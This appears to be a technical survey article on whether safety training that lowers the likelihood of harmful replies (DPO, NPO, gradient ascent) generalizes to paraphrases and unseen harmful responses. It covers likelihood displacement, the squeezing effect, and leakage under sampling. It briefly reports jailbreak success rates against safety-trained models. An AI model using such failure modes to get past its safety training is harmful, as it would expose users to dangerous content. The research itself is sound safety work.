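# Does Lowering the Likelihood of Specific Harmful Texts Generalize to Paraphrases and Unseen Harmful Responses?

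## What it means to make a harmful text less likely

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse requests for dangerous, illegal or abusive material. In much of this training, developers pair a harmful request with a reply that complies with it, then adjust the model until that reply becomes less probable. They can't collect every harmful reply, so the method is worth using only if its effect extends to paraphrases of the collected replies, other harmful advice on the same subject, and requests they didn't anticipate. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and experiments have produced mixed results. Most of these experiments date from 2023 to 2025 and used open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

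### The probability of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax scales these probabilities so that they add up to one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

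Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ denotes the tokens before $y_k$. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the product, so the log-likelihood of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A four-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.009 and a log-likelihood of about −4.7.

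Real replies are longer, and their log-likelihoods are far lower. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the good replies in ordinary chat data through training. The replies' average log-likelihood started at about −130, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 10<sup>56</sup>.

Since the token probabilities sum to one at every step, the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt also sum to one. If training lowers the probability of some replies, the probability of others must rise by the same total. For a single long reply with a probability of one in 10<sup>56</sup>, this amount is negligible. But training acts on tokens, and many replies share a token, so the shift can be much larger. Suppose that a model opens its reply to some harmful question with "First" 60% of the time, and that training cuts this to 10%. The lost 50 percentage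 points must go to other openings. They may go to "I", which begins many refusals, or to "Start", which may begin the same advice.

### Preference pairs and three losses

Safety training often uses triples of a harmful prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the simplest case the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected response is harmful. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, built such triples from 100 questions in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama 3 wrote the harmful responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, had the model being trained write both replies to each prompt. A second model then labeled each reply as a refusal or not, and refusals ranked higher. With this method both replies in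 a pair can be refusals, so the rejected response need not be harmful.

What training does with a triple depends on the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the most common one, DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

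The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training triples. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Each logarithm measures how far a response's log-likelihood has moved from its value under the reference model. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each training step pushes the log-likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on both.

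That weight shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens, and it shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about half its initial value once the gap has widened by 10 log units, and to about 1% once it has widened by 50. Only the gap enters the loss, so a model can lower the loss by raising the likelihood of the preferred response, lowering that of the rejected one, or lowering both as long as the rejected one's falls faster.

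Gradient ascent needs no preferred response. Ordinary training descends on the prediction error for a text, and gradient ascent climbs it. Written as a loss to minimize, it is simply the log-likelihood of the unwanted texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$D_f$, the forget set, holds the prompts and replies that the developers want to suppress. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied this loss to harmful answers, because bad replies are far cheaper to collect from users and testers than good ones are to have people write. ("Unlearning" means removing specific content from a trained model.) The loss makes the listed texts less likely without specifying what should replace them. It also has no lower bound, since a log-likelihood can keep falling indefinitely, and it pushes just as hard on a text that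 is already very improbable. Long training runs therefore ruin the model. To prevent this, they had to add a term that trains the model to give random, unrelated replies to the harmful prompts and another that keeps its output on ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a brake on gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it by deleting the preferred response from DPO:

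$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the reply's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

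which equals 1 at the start and fades as the text becomes unlikely relative to the reference model. Take a reply that has become a hundred times less probable than it was. With $\beta = 1$ the weight is about 0.02 and the push has all but stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is still about 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

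Developers combine these methods. Safe Unlearning, a training recipe from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, adds together an NPO-style term that lowers the likelihood of harmful responses, a term that raises the likelihood of refusals, and a term that preserves helpful answers to harmless questions. When such a recipe makes a model safer, the gain need not come from the first term.

### How far suppression might reach

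Suppose that a training example pairs the question "How do I shoplift without getting caught?" with a rejected response that advises waiting until the staff are busy. The suppression could carry over at four levels:

1. The exact text: the rejected response itself, word for word.
2. A paraphrase: the same advice about busy staff in different words.
3. A different harmful response to the same prompt, for instance one about removing security tags.
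4. Harmful responses to prompts that never appeared in training, such as a question about forging a prescription.

Training acts directly only on the exact text, and all three losses will make that text less likely if training runs long enough. Developers also want paraphrases and unseen harmful responses to become less likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes paraphrases in its definition of the task, so a model that avoids the target text but still produces rewordings of it has failed. Yao and colleagues list harmless output on unseen harmful prompts as a separate goal.

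An attacker can also reword the question. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a play. It may lead the model to give a reply at any of the four levels, including the exact text that training made unlikely as an answer to the plain question.

### Scoring texts and sampling replies

One way to check a model is to hand it a finished text and compute how probable the model finds it. The log-likelihood serves for this, but it falls with length, which makes short and long replies hard to compare. Perplexity corrects for length:

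$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean the text is less likely. The four-token reply above has a perplexity of about 3.2. Scoring suits questions about paraphrases because the experimenter can write a paraphrase and track its score. Ren and Sutherland scored the original replies to 500 prompts, along with ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, after every 25 training updates.

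The other way is to let the model write its own replies to harmful prompts and have a judge, usually another model, label them. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that draw a harmful response, and experimenters commonly measure it on both jailbreaks and plain questions. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, after about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, a small model that Yao and colleagues trained answered harmful questions with only blank space.

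A sampling check also depends on how the experimenter draws the replies. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at every step and yields one fixed reply per prompt, whereas deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that every leading unlearning method it tested leaked information under random sampling, and argues for judging the whole distribution of outputs. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked an NPO-trained model for a bus route number from a news story it was supposed to have forgotten. The greedy reply was nonsense about debris, but the worst of 64 random samples began with the correct number. Even a model that gives a harmful response only 1% of the time has about a 47% chance of giving at least one in 64 tries.

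A model can assign a text very low probability and still generate similar content when sampled. Li and colleagues used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget facts about invented authors, one of whom, according to the training text, "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." The probability score of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked which language the author writes in, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The score measured only the original wording, and the model could still state the fact in other words. The content here is harmless, but Yao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch on harmful data in 2023 with OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the trained harmful texts had risen above 60, which made those texts extremely improbable, but the model still gave harmful responses to the same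 kind of question.

Attack success rate and likelihood can also disagree in the other direction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at a large $\beta$ and tested it on harmful questions outside the training set. On plain questions the attack success rate fell from 25% to zero, while the perplexity of pre-written harmful responses rose only from 1.71 to 2.2. The units explain part of this mismatch. Over a 200-token reply, that small rise in perplexity lowers the log-likelihood by about 50, which is enough to keep the reply from ever being sampled. But the zero also overstated the model's robustness, since handwritten jailbreaks still worked 24.1% of the time and an automated method that keeps refining its prompts worked 48% of the time. Neither measure can replace the other, and a claim that suppression "generalizes" is hard to assess without knowing which one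 it is based on.

### Two rival expectations

Suppressing one harmful text should also suppress similar ones, because a model uses the same parameters for all its replies. An update aimed at one text also changes the likelihood of texts the model processes in a similar way, generally in the same direction but by less. Ren and Sutherland compare this to an image classifier that becomes more likely to predict a 9 after training on 4s. Harmful responses may be unusually similar to one another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless responses form separate clusters, and that harmful responses to different questions share steps and stock phrases. If so, a paraphrase should become less likely almost as fast as the original, and unlearning responses about theft should also make responses about bomb-making somewhat less likely.

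The opposite expectation follows from the fact that probabilities have a fixed sum. Any probability the target loses must go to other texts, and Li and colleagues argue that most of it goes to texts that were already likely under the model, which tend to be rewordings of the target. More recent evidence also shows that training can make a model's likeliest outputs even likelier. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO on a small open model, Pythia-410M, lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35, but raised that of the model's single likeliest output by 5.85. This shift is harmless if that output is a refusal, but if it is compliance, training meant to make a model safer can make it less safe. Razin and colleagues saw this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

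Both effects can act on the same paraphrase at once. Its resemblance to the target lowers its probability, but because it started out likely, it also stands to gain probability that the target loses. The stronger effect may well differ between a close rewording and a harmful response to an unrelated question.

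## Theory: what the training objective leaves undecided

### The loss fixes only a ratio

When training makes a rejected response less likely, other texts must gain what it loses. Nothing in the DPO loss determines which ones. For a single triple, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

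The reference probabilities stay constant during training, so the model affects the loss only through the ratio between its own two probabilities. Doubling or halving both leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination". Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, illustrate it with a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%. With $\beta = 1$, two very different outcomes then have the same loss:

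| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 40% | 2% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Outcome B | 0.4% | 0.02% | 99.58% | 0.10 |

(Asadi and colleagues print 0.1% for the preferred response in outcome B, but the value that satisfies their equation is 0.4%.) The rejected response becomes twice as likely as before training in outcome A, while both responses become much rarer in outcome B. The loss also stays the same whether the other replies are all refusals or all harmful advice that nobody collected.

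Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyzed the extreme case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. A model then reaches the lowest possible loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response any probability above zero. It can put nearly all its probability on texts that appear nowhere in the training data and still be optimal. Changing $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because it alters the speed of training but not which models are optimal.

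Guo and colleagues give another reason to expect drift toward outcome B. Before preference training, both responses are far more likely than meaningless strings, so ordinary forgetting tends to lower their probability. Once the gap between them is wide enough, the loss barely pushes either one back up. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves. Gradient ascent and NPO leave even more undecided because their losses include only the texts to suppress.

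### Solutions that PPO excludes

DPO began as a shortcut for an older procedure, in which developers first use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any reply a score $r(x,y)$. The language model then writes its own replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains it to maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

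The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. For a given reward, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that the solutions PPO can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find.

The first half of the proof shows that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The reward model's training loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels and the loss equals the DPO loss of $\pi^*$. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and a model that is optimal for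 a best-fitting reward reaches it.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues need a DPO solution that PPO can't reach. They use a toy problem with three replies and a single preference pair:

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the model's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so the model can assign 90% of its probability to $y_3$. PPO excludes this solution because its optimal probability for each response is proportional to the reference probability times a reward term, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. If $y_3$ were a harmful reply missing from the preference pairs, DPO could make it the model's usual answer.

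But the example depends on that zero. A softmax gives every token some probability, so real reference models don't assign zero to any text. Once $y_3$ has even a tiny reference probability, any model $\pi$ that gives every reply some probability is PPO's optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reward model can output any value, PPO can then get as close to the bad solution as DPO can. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object for a different reason, that the construction lets the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes people's preferences are perfectly consistent. They prove a similar failure for DPO under milder assumptions, though their example also includes a reply that the reference model never gives.

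Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation that doesn't depend on the zero, with eight prompts, eight possible replies and small neural networks in place of language models. DPO raised the probability of one reply that no pair covered from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model, trained on the same pairs, also misjudged some uncovered replies, giving them high scores, but PPO's drift penalty kept their probabilities low.

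### The safety experiment

Their larger test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 prompts, each with two replies and labels for which reply is safer, which is more helpful, and whether each is safe at all. They preferred the more helpful reply when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started with Llama 2 7B after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They evaluated the trained models' replies for safety and helpfulness with the dataset's own evaluation models, which were not used in training.

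| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe replies | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe replies | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe replies | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own replies, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own replies, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
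| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

From the same starting model, PPO gained 58 points in safety and DPO only 14. Much of DPO's shortfall came from the data. When both replies in a pair are unsafe, training favors one harmful reply over the other. Removing such pairs raised the safety rate by 9 points, and moving the starting model closer to the data helped even more. When DPO was trained in rounds on the model's own replies, with a reward model ranking fresh samples each round, it caught up with PPO on safety but stayed far behind on helpfulness.

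Every version of DPO made the model safer than it was at the start. Xu and colleagues interpret the gap between DPO and PPO as a sign that DPO favors replies outside the preference pairs. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they didn't track the likelihood of such replies on this dataset.

### Why the rejected response falls faster

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, point out that Xu and colleagues' proof compares only the end points of training and doesn't explain how a model gets to a bad one. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the model's probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, their expressions simplify to

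$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{w}{\pi^+}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{w}{\pi^-}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta\,\alpha z^\beta}{1 + \alpha z^\beta}$$

with $z = \pi^-/\pi^+$ and $\alpha = (\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x))^\beta$. The gradient on the rejected response is larger than the one on the preferred response by a factor of $\pi^+/\pi^-$. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and both responses start at a probability of 0.1. Both gradients then have a size of 0.5. If the rejected response falls to 0.001 while the preferred one stays put, the gradients are about 39 and 0.39.

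Yan and colleagues derive three properties from this. First, the likelihood of the rejected response drops drastically. Second, the push to raise the likelihood of the preferred response weakens until training does little except suppress the rejected one. Third, the likelihood of the preferred response starts to fall too, because the two responses often share tokens and phrasing, and the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data.

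They reproduced the sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, of which four were preferred, four were rejected and two appeared in no pair. Each preferred or rejected response started at a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the probability of the preferred responses first rose while that of the rejected ones fell. Later the probability of the preferred responses fell too, and that of the two unseen responses rose.

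The gradient argument is weaker than it looks because it is based on changes in probability. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite. But DPO's gradients on the two log-likelihoods are also equal and opposite, with the same weight, $w$. The important difference is that reward scores can move independently, whereas probabilities must add up to one.

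A year later, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Rethinking DPO*. They set the reference probabilities to 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one, then plotted the loss for every combination of the trained model's two probabilities. The loss was lowest wherever the rejected response's probability was near zero, almost regardless of the preferred response's probability. They also trained a small, randomly initialized network on four prompts with four responses each, two of which appeared in no preference pair. DPO failed to keep the probabilities of these unseen responses low, particularly on two of the prompts. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is extreme and that the network may drift further than a language model would.

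They also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 100 epochs on 1% of a general preference dataset. The log-likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, the rejected one's faster, and the log of their combined probability fell too. They interpret the fall in combined probability as a shift toward unseen responses. But two replies of ordinary length have a negligible combined probability, so the shift matters only if the many replies that resemble them also lose probability. They consider this likely but didn't measure it. The model's output did get worse. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, it repeated one line of algebra over and over.

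### The starting model and the shared weights

The loss permits leakage to unseen harmful replies, but that doesn't mean leakage happens. Training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, so it reaches only some of the solutions that the loss permits.

Consider a model that stores one independent number, called a logit, for each possible reply, and turns these into probabilities with a softmax. The log-ratio of two replies is then the difference between their logits. Each DPO step adds something to the preferred response's logit and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one's. Suppose that a harmful reply starts at 60%, a refusal at 10%, and all unseen replies together at 30%:

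| Change in each of the two logits | Harmful reply | Refusal | Unseen replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 7% | 66% | 27% |

The refusal gains probability at every step. Fisch and colleagues' degenerate optima exist in this kind of model too, but gradient descent doesn't move toward them. The unseen replies gain probability at first, because the harmful reply was so likely at the start, and lose it later. If the refusal had been more likely than the harmful reply at the start, the unseen replies would have lost probability from the first step.

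The probabilities of all unseen replies always change by the same factor, whether the reply is a paraphrase of the harmful one or a refusal, so there is neither generalization nor selective leakage. The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose, a penalty covering all replies, also aims to keep every unseen reply at the same multiple of its reference probability.

Real models compute all their probabilities from shared weights, so these proportions don't hold. Yan and colleagues' toy network shares weights, which is probably why the probability of its preferred responses eventually fell. Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple bag-of-words model, in which a reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities regardless of order. For example, the vocabulary might be four equally likely words ("I", "can", "cannot" and "help"), with "I cannot help" as the preferred response and "I can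 help" as the rejected one. The responses differ in one word, so DPO raises the logit of "cannot" and lowers that of "can". Once each logit has moved by 3, the harmful reply's probability is close to zero, but the refusal's has also fallen, from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "cannot cannot cannot" has risen from 1.6% to 75%.

Most of the freed probability has gone to harmless nonsense that was not in the training data. Song and colleagues describe a more useful version of the same effect. In a model with linear shared weights and sufficiently varied data, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in every training pair and raise that of a better response that appears in none of them. So a drop in the preferred response's probability does not by itself mean that training has failed. The same paper also shows that without shared weights, DPO can raise the probability of a bad response.

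The starting model also affects results in experiments. Yan and colleagues repeated their toy test with some responses starting at a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.12, to imitate text the model would rarely write itself. Leakage to unseen responses was mildest when both responses in a pair were likely at the start. In a test on math problems with the open model Baichuan2-13B, DPO on the model's own answers raised the share of answers with full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, while DPO on answers from other sources lowered it to 26.8%. With the 33-billion-parameter version, both kinds of data gave a small gain, and the results differed by less than a percentage point.

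### What a reward model and sampling add

DPO evaluates only the replies in its preference pairs. PPO has the model write new replies during training, and the reward model scores each one. If suppressing one harmful reply makes an unseen one more common, that reply will appear among PPO's samples, and a low score will make it less likely.

This safeguard has two limits. The reward model was trained on the same pairs, so it must also generalize to give unfamiliar harmful replies low scores. And a reply that the language model gives once in 100,000 tries will rarely be among the samples.

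The drift penalty also covers unseen replies, because PPO computes it on the model's samples. Song and colleagues prove that if reward scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence, which measures drift as the trained model's average log-ratio to the reference model, can't exceed $2R/\beta$. This follows because the trained model must do at least as well on $J$ as the reference model does, and their rewards can differ by at most $2R$. DPO has no such guarantee, and PPO's can be loose. With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 100, so the trained model could always give a reply whose log-likelihood under the reference model is −100. It could also always give a harmful reply that the reference model already gives fairly often, and stay well within the limit.

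In a direct comparison, sampling made little difference to safety unless the preference data was bad. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on the same five datasets. PPO averaged 2.3 points higher on two safety benchmarks, but almost all of that gap came from one dataset, votes by users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, who apparently often preferred toxic replies. Training on these votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets the two methods were less than a point apart, and DPO was slightly ahead on three of them.

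## Theory: how one training step moves the likelihood of other texts

Because the same parameters determine the likelihood of every reply, each training step also changes the likelihood of texts outside the training data. Ren and Sutherland derive a formula for this effect. When training lowers the likelihood of a text, one part of the formula accounts for the drop in the likelihood of similar texts, and another accounts for the lost probability moving to the rest.

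### Three factors in one update

Consider replies of a single token first. The model computes one logit per token from the context, the text it has read so far. Suppose that one training step acts on the token $y_u$ in the context $x_u$. In any other context $x_o$, the log-probabilities of all tokens then change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

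where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of $\eta$. The factors act from right to left.

$G$, the prediction gap, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the trained context. In ordinary training, it equals the model's probability for each token, with 1 subtracted for the target token. Gradient ascent flips the sign. If a model opens a reply with "First" 60% of the time, "I" 30% and "Start" 10%, a gradient ascent step on "First" pushes the three logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, before the other factors scale these numbers. So the step also pushes up the tokens it doesn't target, and the most likely of them gets the largest push. NPO multiplies the gap by its fading weight. DPO has one gap for each response, with opposite signs.

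$K$, the similarity kernel, carries the push to the other context. It is the product of two gradient matrices,

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\; \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. Its entries are large when the parameter changes that move a logit in one context also move a logit in the other. The kernel is simplest if training changes only the model's last layer. It then comes down to one number, the inner product of the two contexts' hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers with which the model represents the text it has read so far, and an inner product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The other context gets the same push on the same tokens, scaled by how alike the two contexts are to the model.

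$A$, the normalizer, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Because probabilities sum to one, it subtracts an average:

$$\Delta \log \pi_i = \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j\, \Delta z_j$$

A token becomes more probable only if the change in its logit is greater than the probability-weighted average change. A token whose logit stays the same therefore becomes more probable when the other logits fall.

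For longer texts, the formula sums the same product over every pair of token positions, one from each text. A trained reply of 200 tokens and a paraphrase of 150 tokens make 30,000 pairs, each with its own kernel.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares this with the analysis of forces on a moving object. The prediction gap is the source of the force, and similarity and normalization modify it. When ordinary training raises the likelihood of a reply, similarity raises the likelihood of its paraphrases while normalization lowers it. Similarity has the larger effect early on, but as the model learns the reply, the prediction gap closes and normalization has the larger effect.

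Suppressing a text reverses both effects, so similarity lowers the likelihood of a paraphrase and normalization raises it. The push on the target's logit is proportional to one minus the target's probability. It therefore grows as gradient ascent makes the target less likely, whereas in ordinary training it fades as the target becomes more likely.

### What counts as similar

Nobody computes the full kernel for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a billion parameters, a single gradient matrix has 50 trillion entries. Ren and Sutherland instead measured how much a text's log-probabilities changed after an update and divided by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel.

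The analysis assumes that a training text's relative influence on other texts stays fairly stable during training. When measured for a dozen kinds of reply, from paraphrases to shuffled words, the bound held roughly steady under both ordinary training and DPO. On a small image classifier, where the kernel could be computed directly, its size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced which others settled down after the early epochs. These results support the assumption for short fine-tuning runs but don't prove it for long ones.

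Similarity in this sense differs from similarity of meaning. Training a model on ChatGPT's rewording of a reply affected other text written by ChatGPT more than it affected the original reply. If suppression works the same way, it could lower the likelihood of a harmful paraphrase in a new style less than that of an unrelated harmful reply in the old style.

### Both forces in numbers

Suppose a model can give four kinds of reply to a harmful question, each with one logit. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

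| | Refusal | Harmful reply A | Paraphrase of A | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A's logit falls by 2.5 | 0.812 | 0.014 | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| The paraphrase's logit also falls by 1.25 | 0.885 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.063 |

In the second row, only the softmax affects the other replies. A loses nearly all its probability and the other three replies each grow by a factor of 1.16, so the paraphrase becomes more likely. In the third row, the kernel also lowers the paraphrase's logit by half as much as A's, and the paraphrase loses almost two thirds of its probability.

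The paraphrase's probability stays the same if its logit falls by about 0.17, or 7% of A's drop. Even weak kernel similarity would therefore outweigh normalization here, because A started with only 15% of the probability. In the second row, the paraphrase becomes more likely, but the model still becomes safer. The combined probability of the two harmful replies falls from 0.25 to 0.13, since most of A's probability goes to the refusal.

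### The squeezing effect

A real gradient step doesn't lower A's logit alone, because the prediction gap also pushes up every other logit in proportion to its probability. Ren and Sutherland analyze the consequences in a simple classifier whose last layer is the only part that learns. Call the target token $y$, and let $s$ be the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden embedding. One step of gradient ascent on $y$ changes the logits by

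$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

Subtracting the probability-weighted average gives, for a small step,

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\left(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 if one token has nearly all the probability, and $1/V$ if all $V$ tokens are equally likely. Another token becomes more likely only if its own probability plus the target's exceeds the sum of squares.

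In a flat distribution, every other token passes the test and gains equally. In a concentrated distribution, few tokens pass, and even fewer when the target's probability $p_y$ is close to zero. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.80, a second has 0.15, and many rare ones share the rest. The sum of squares is about 0.66, so the second token fails the test. Pushing down one of the rare tokens raises the most likely token and lowers the second, even though the step targets only the rare one. The most likely token other than the target always gains, and Ren and Sutherland prove this for steps of any size.

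The squeezing effect occurs when a training step pushes down a target that is already very unlikely. A target with a probability of 0.00001 has almost no probability left to lose, so the likeliest token gains probability from all the others. The effect appears in a classifier with 50 classes, a handful of which start out likely. When the step pushed down the likeliest class, its probability moved to three other likely classes and the rest barely changed. When the target was a class at about 0.00001, the likeliest class rose sharply and everything else fell, including those three.

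Their language model runs are consistent with this. During eight epochs of DPO, every reply they tracked, including paraphrases, became less likely. But the combined log-likelihood of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-likelihood of the preferred responses had risen under ordinary training. The lost probability had therefore gone to tokens the model already favored.

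Later work extends the idea to reinforcement learning. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained math models with a method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. The share of hard competition problems that a model solved at least once in 128 tries didn't keep rising with more training. They attribute this to squeezing, which would concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions. Alternating this training with phases that teach the model its own less likely answers raised the share by 10 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. The gain is consistent with their explanation, but any method that keeps answers varied could have helped.

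### When squeezing makes a model safer

In the earlier example with the refusal at probability 0.70, only A's logit changed. A single gradient ascent step that lowers it by the same 2.5 also raises the refusal's logit by 2.06 and the paraphrase's by only 0.29. The refusal's probability ends at 0.964 and the paraphrase's at 0.024, even though the step did not suppress the paraphrase through similarity.

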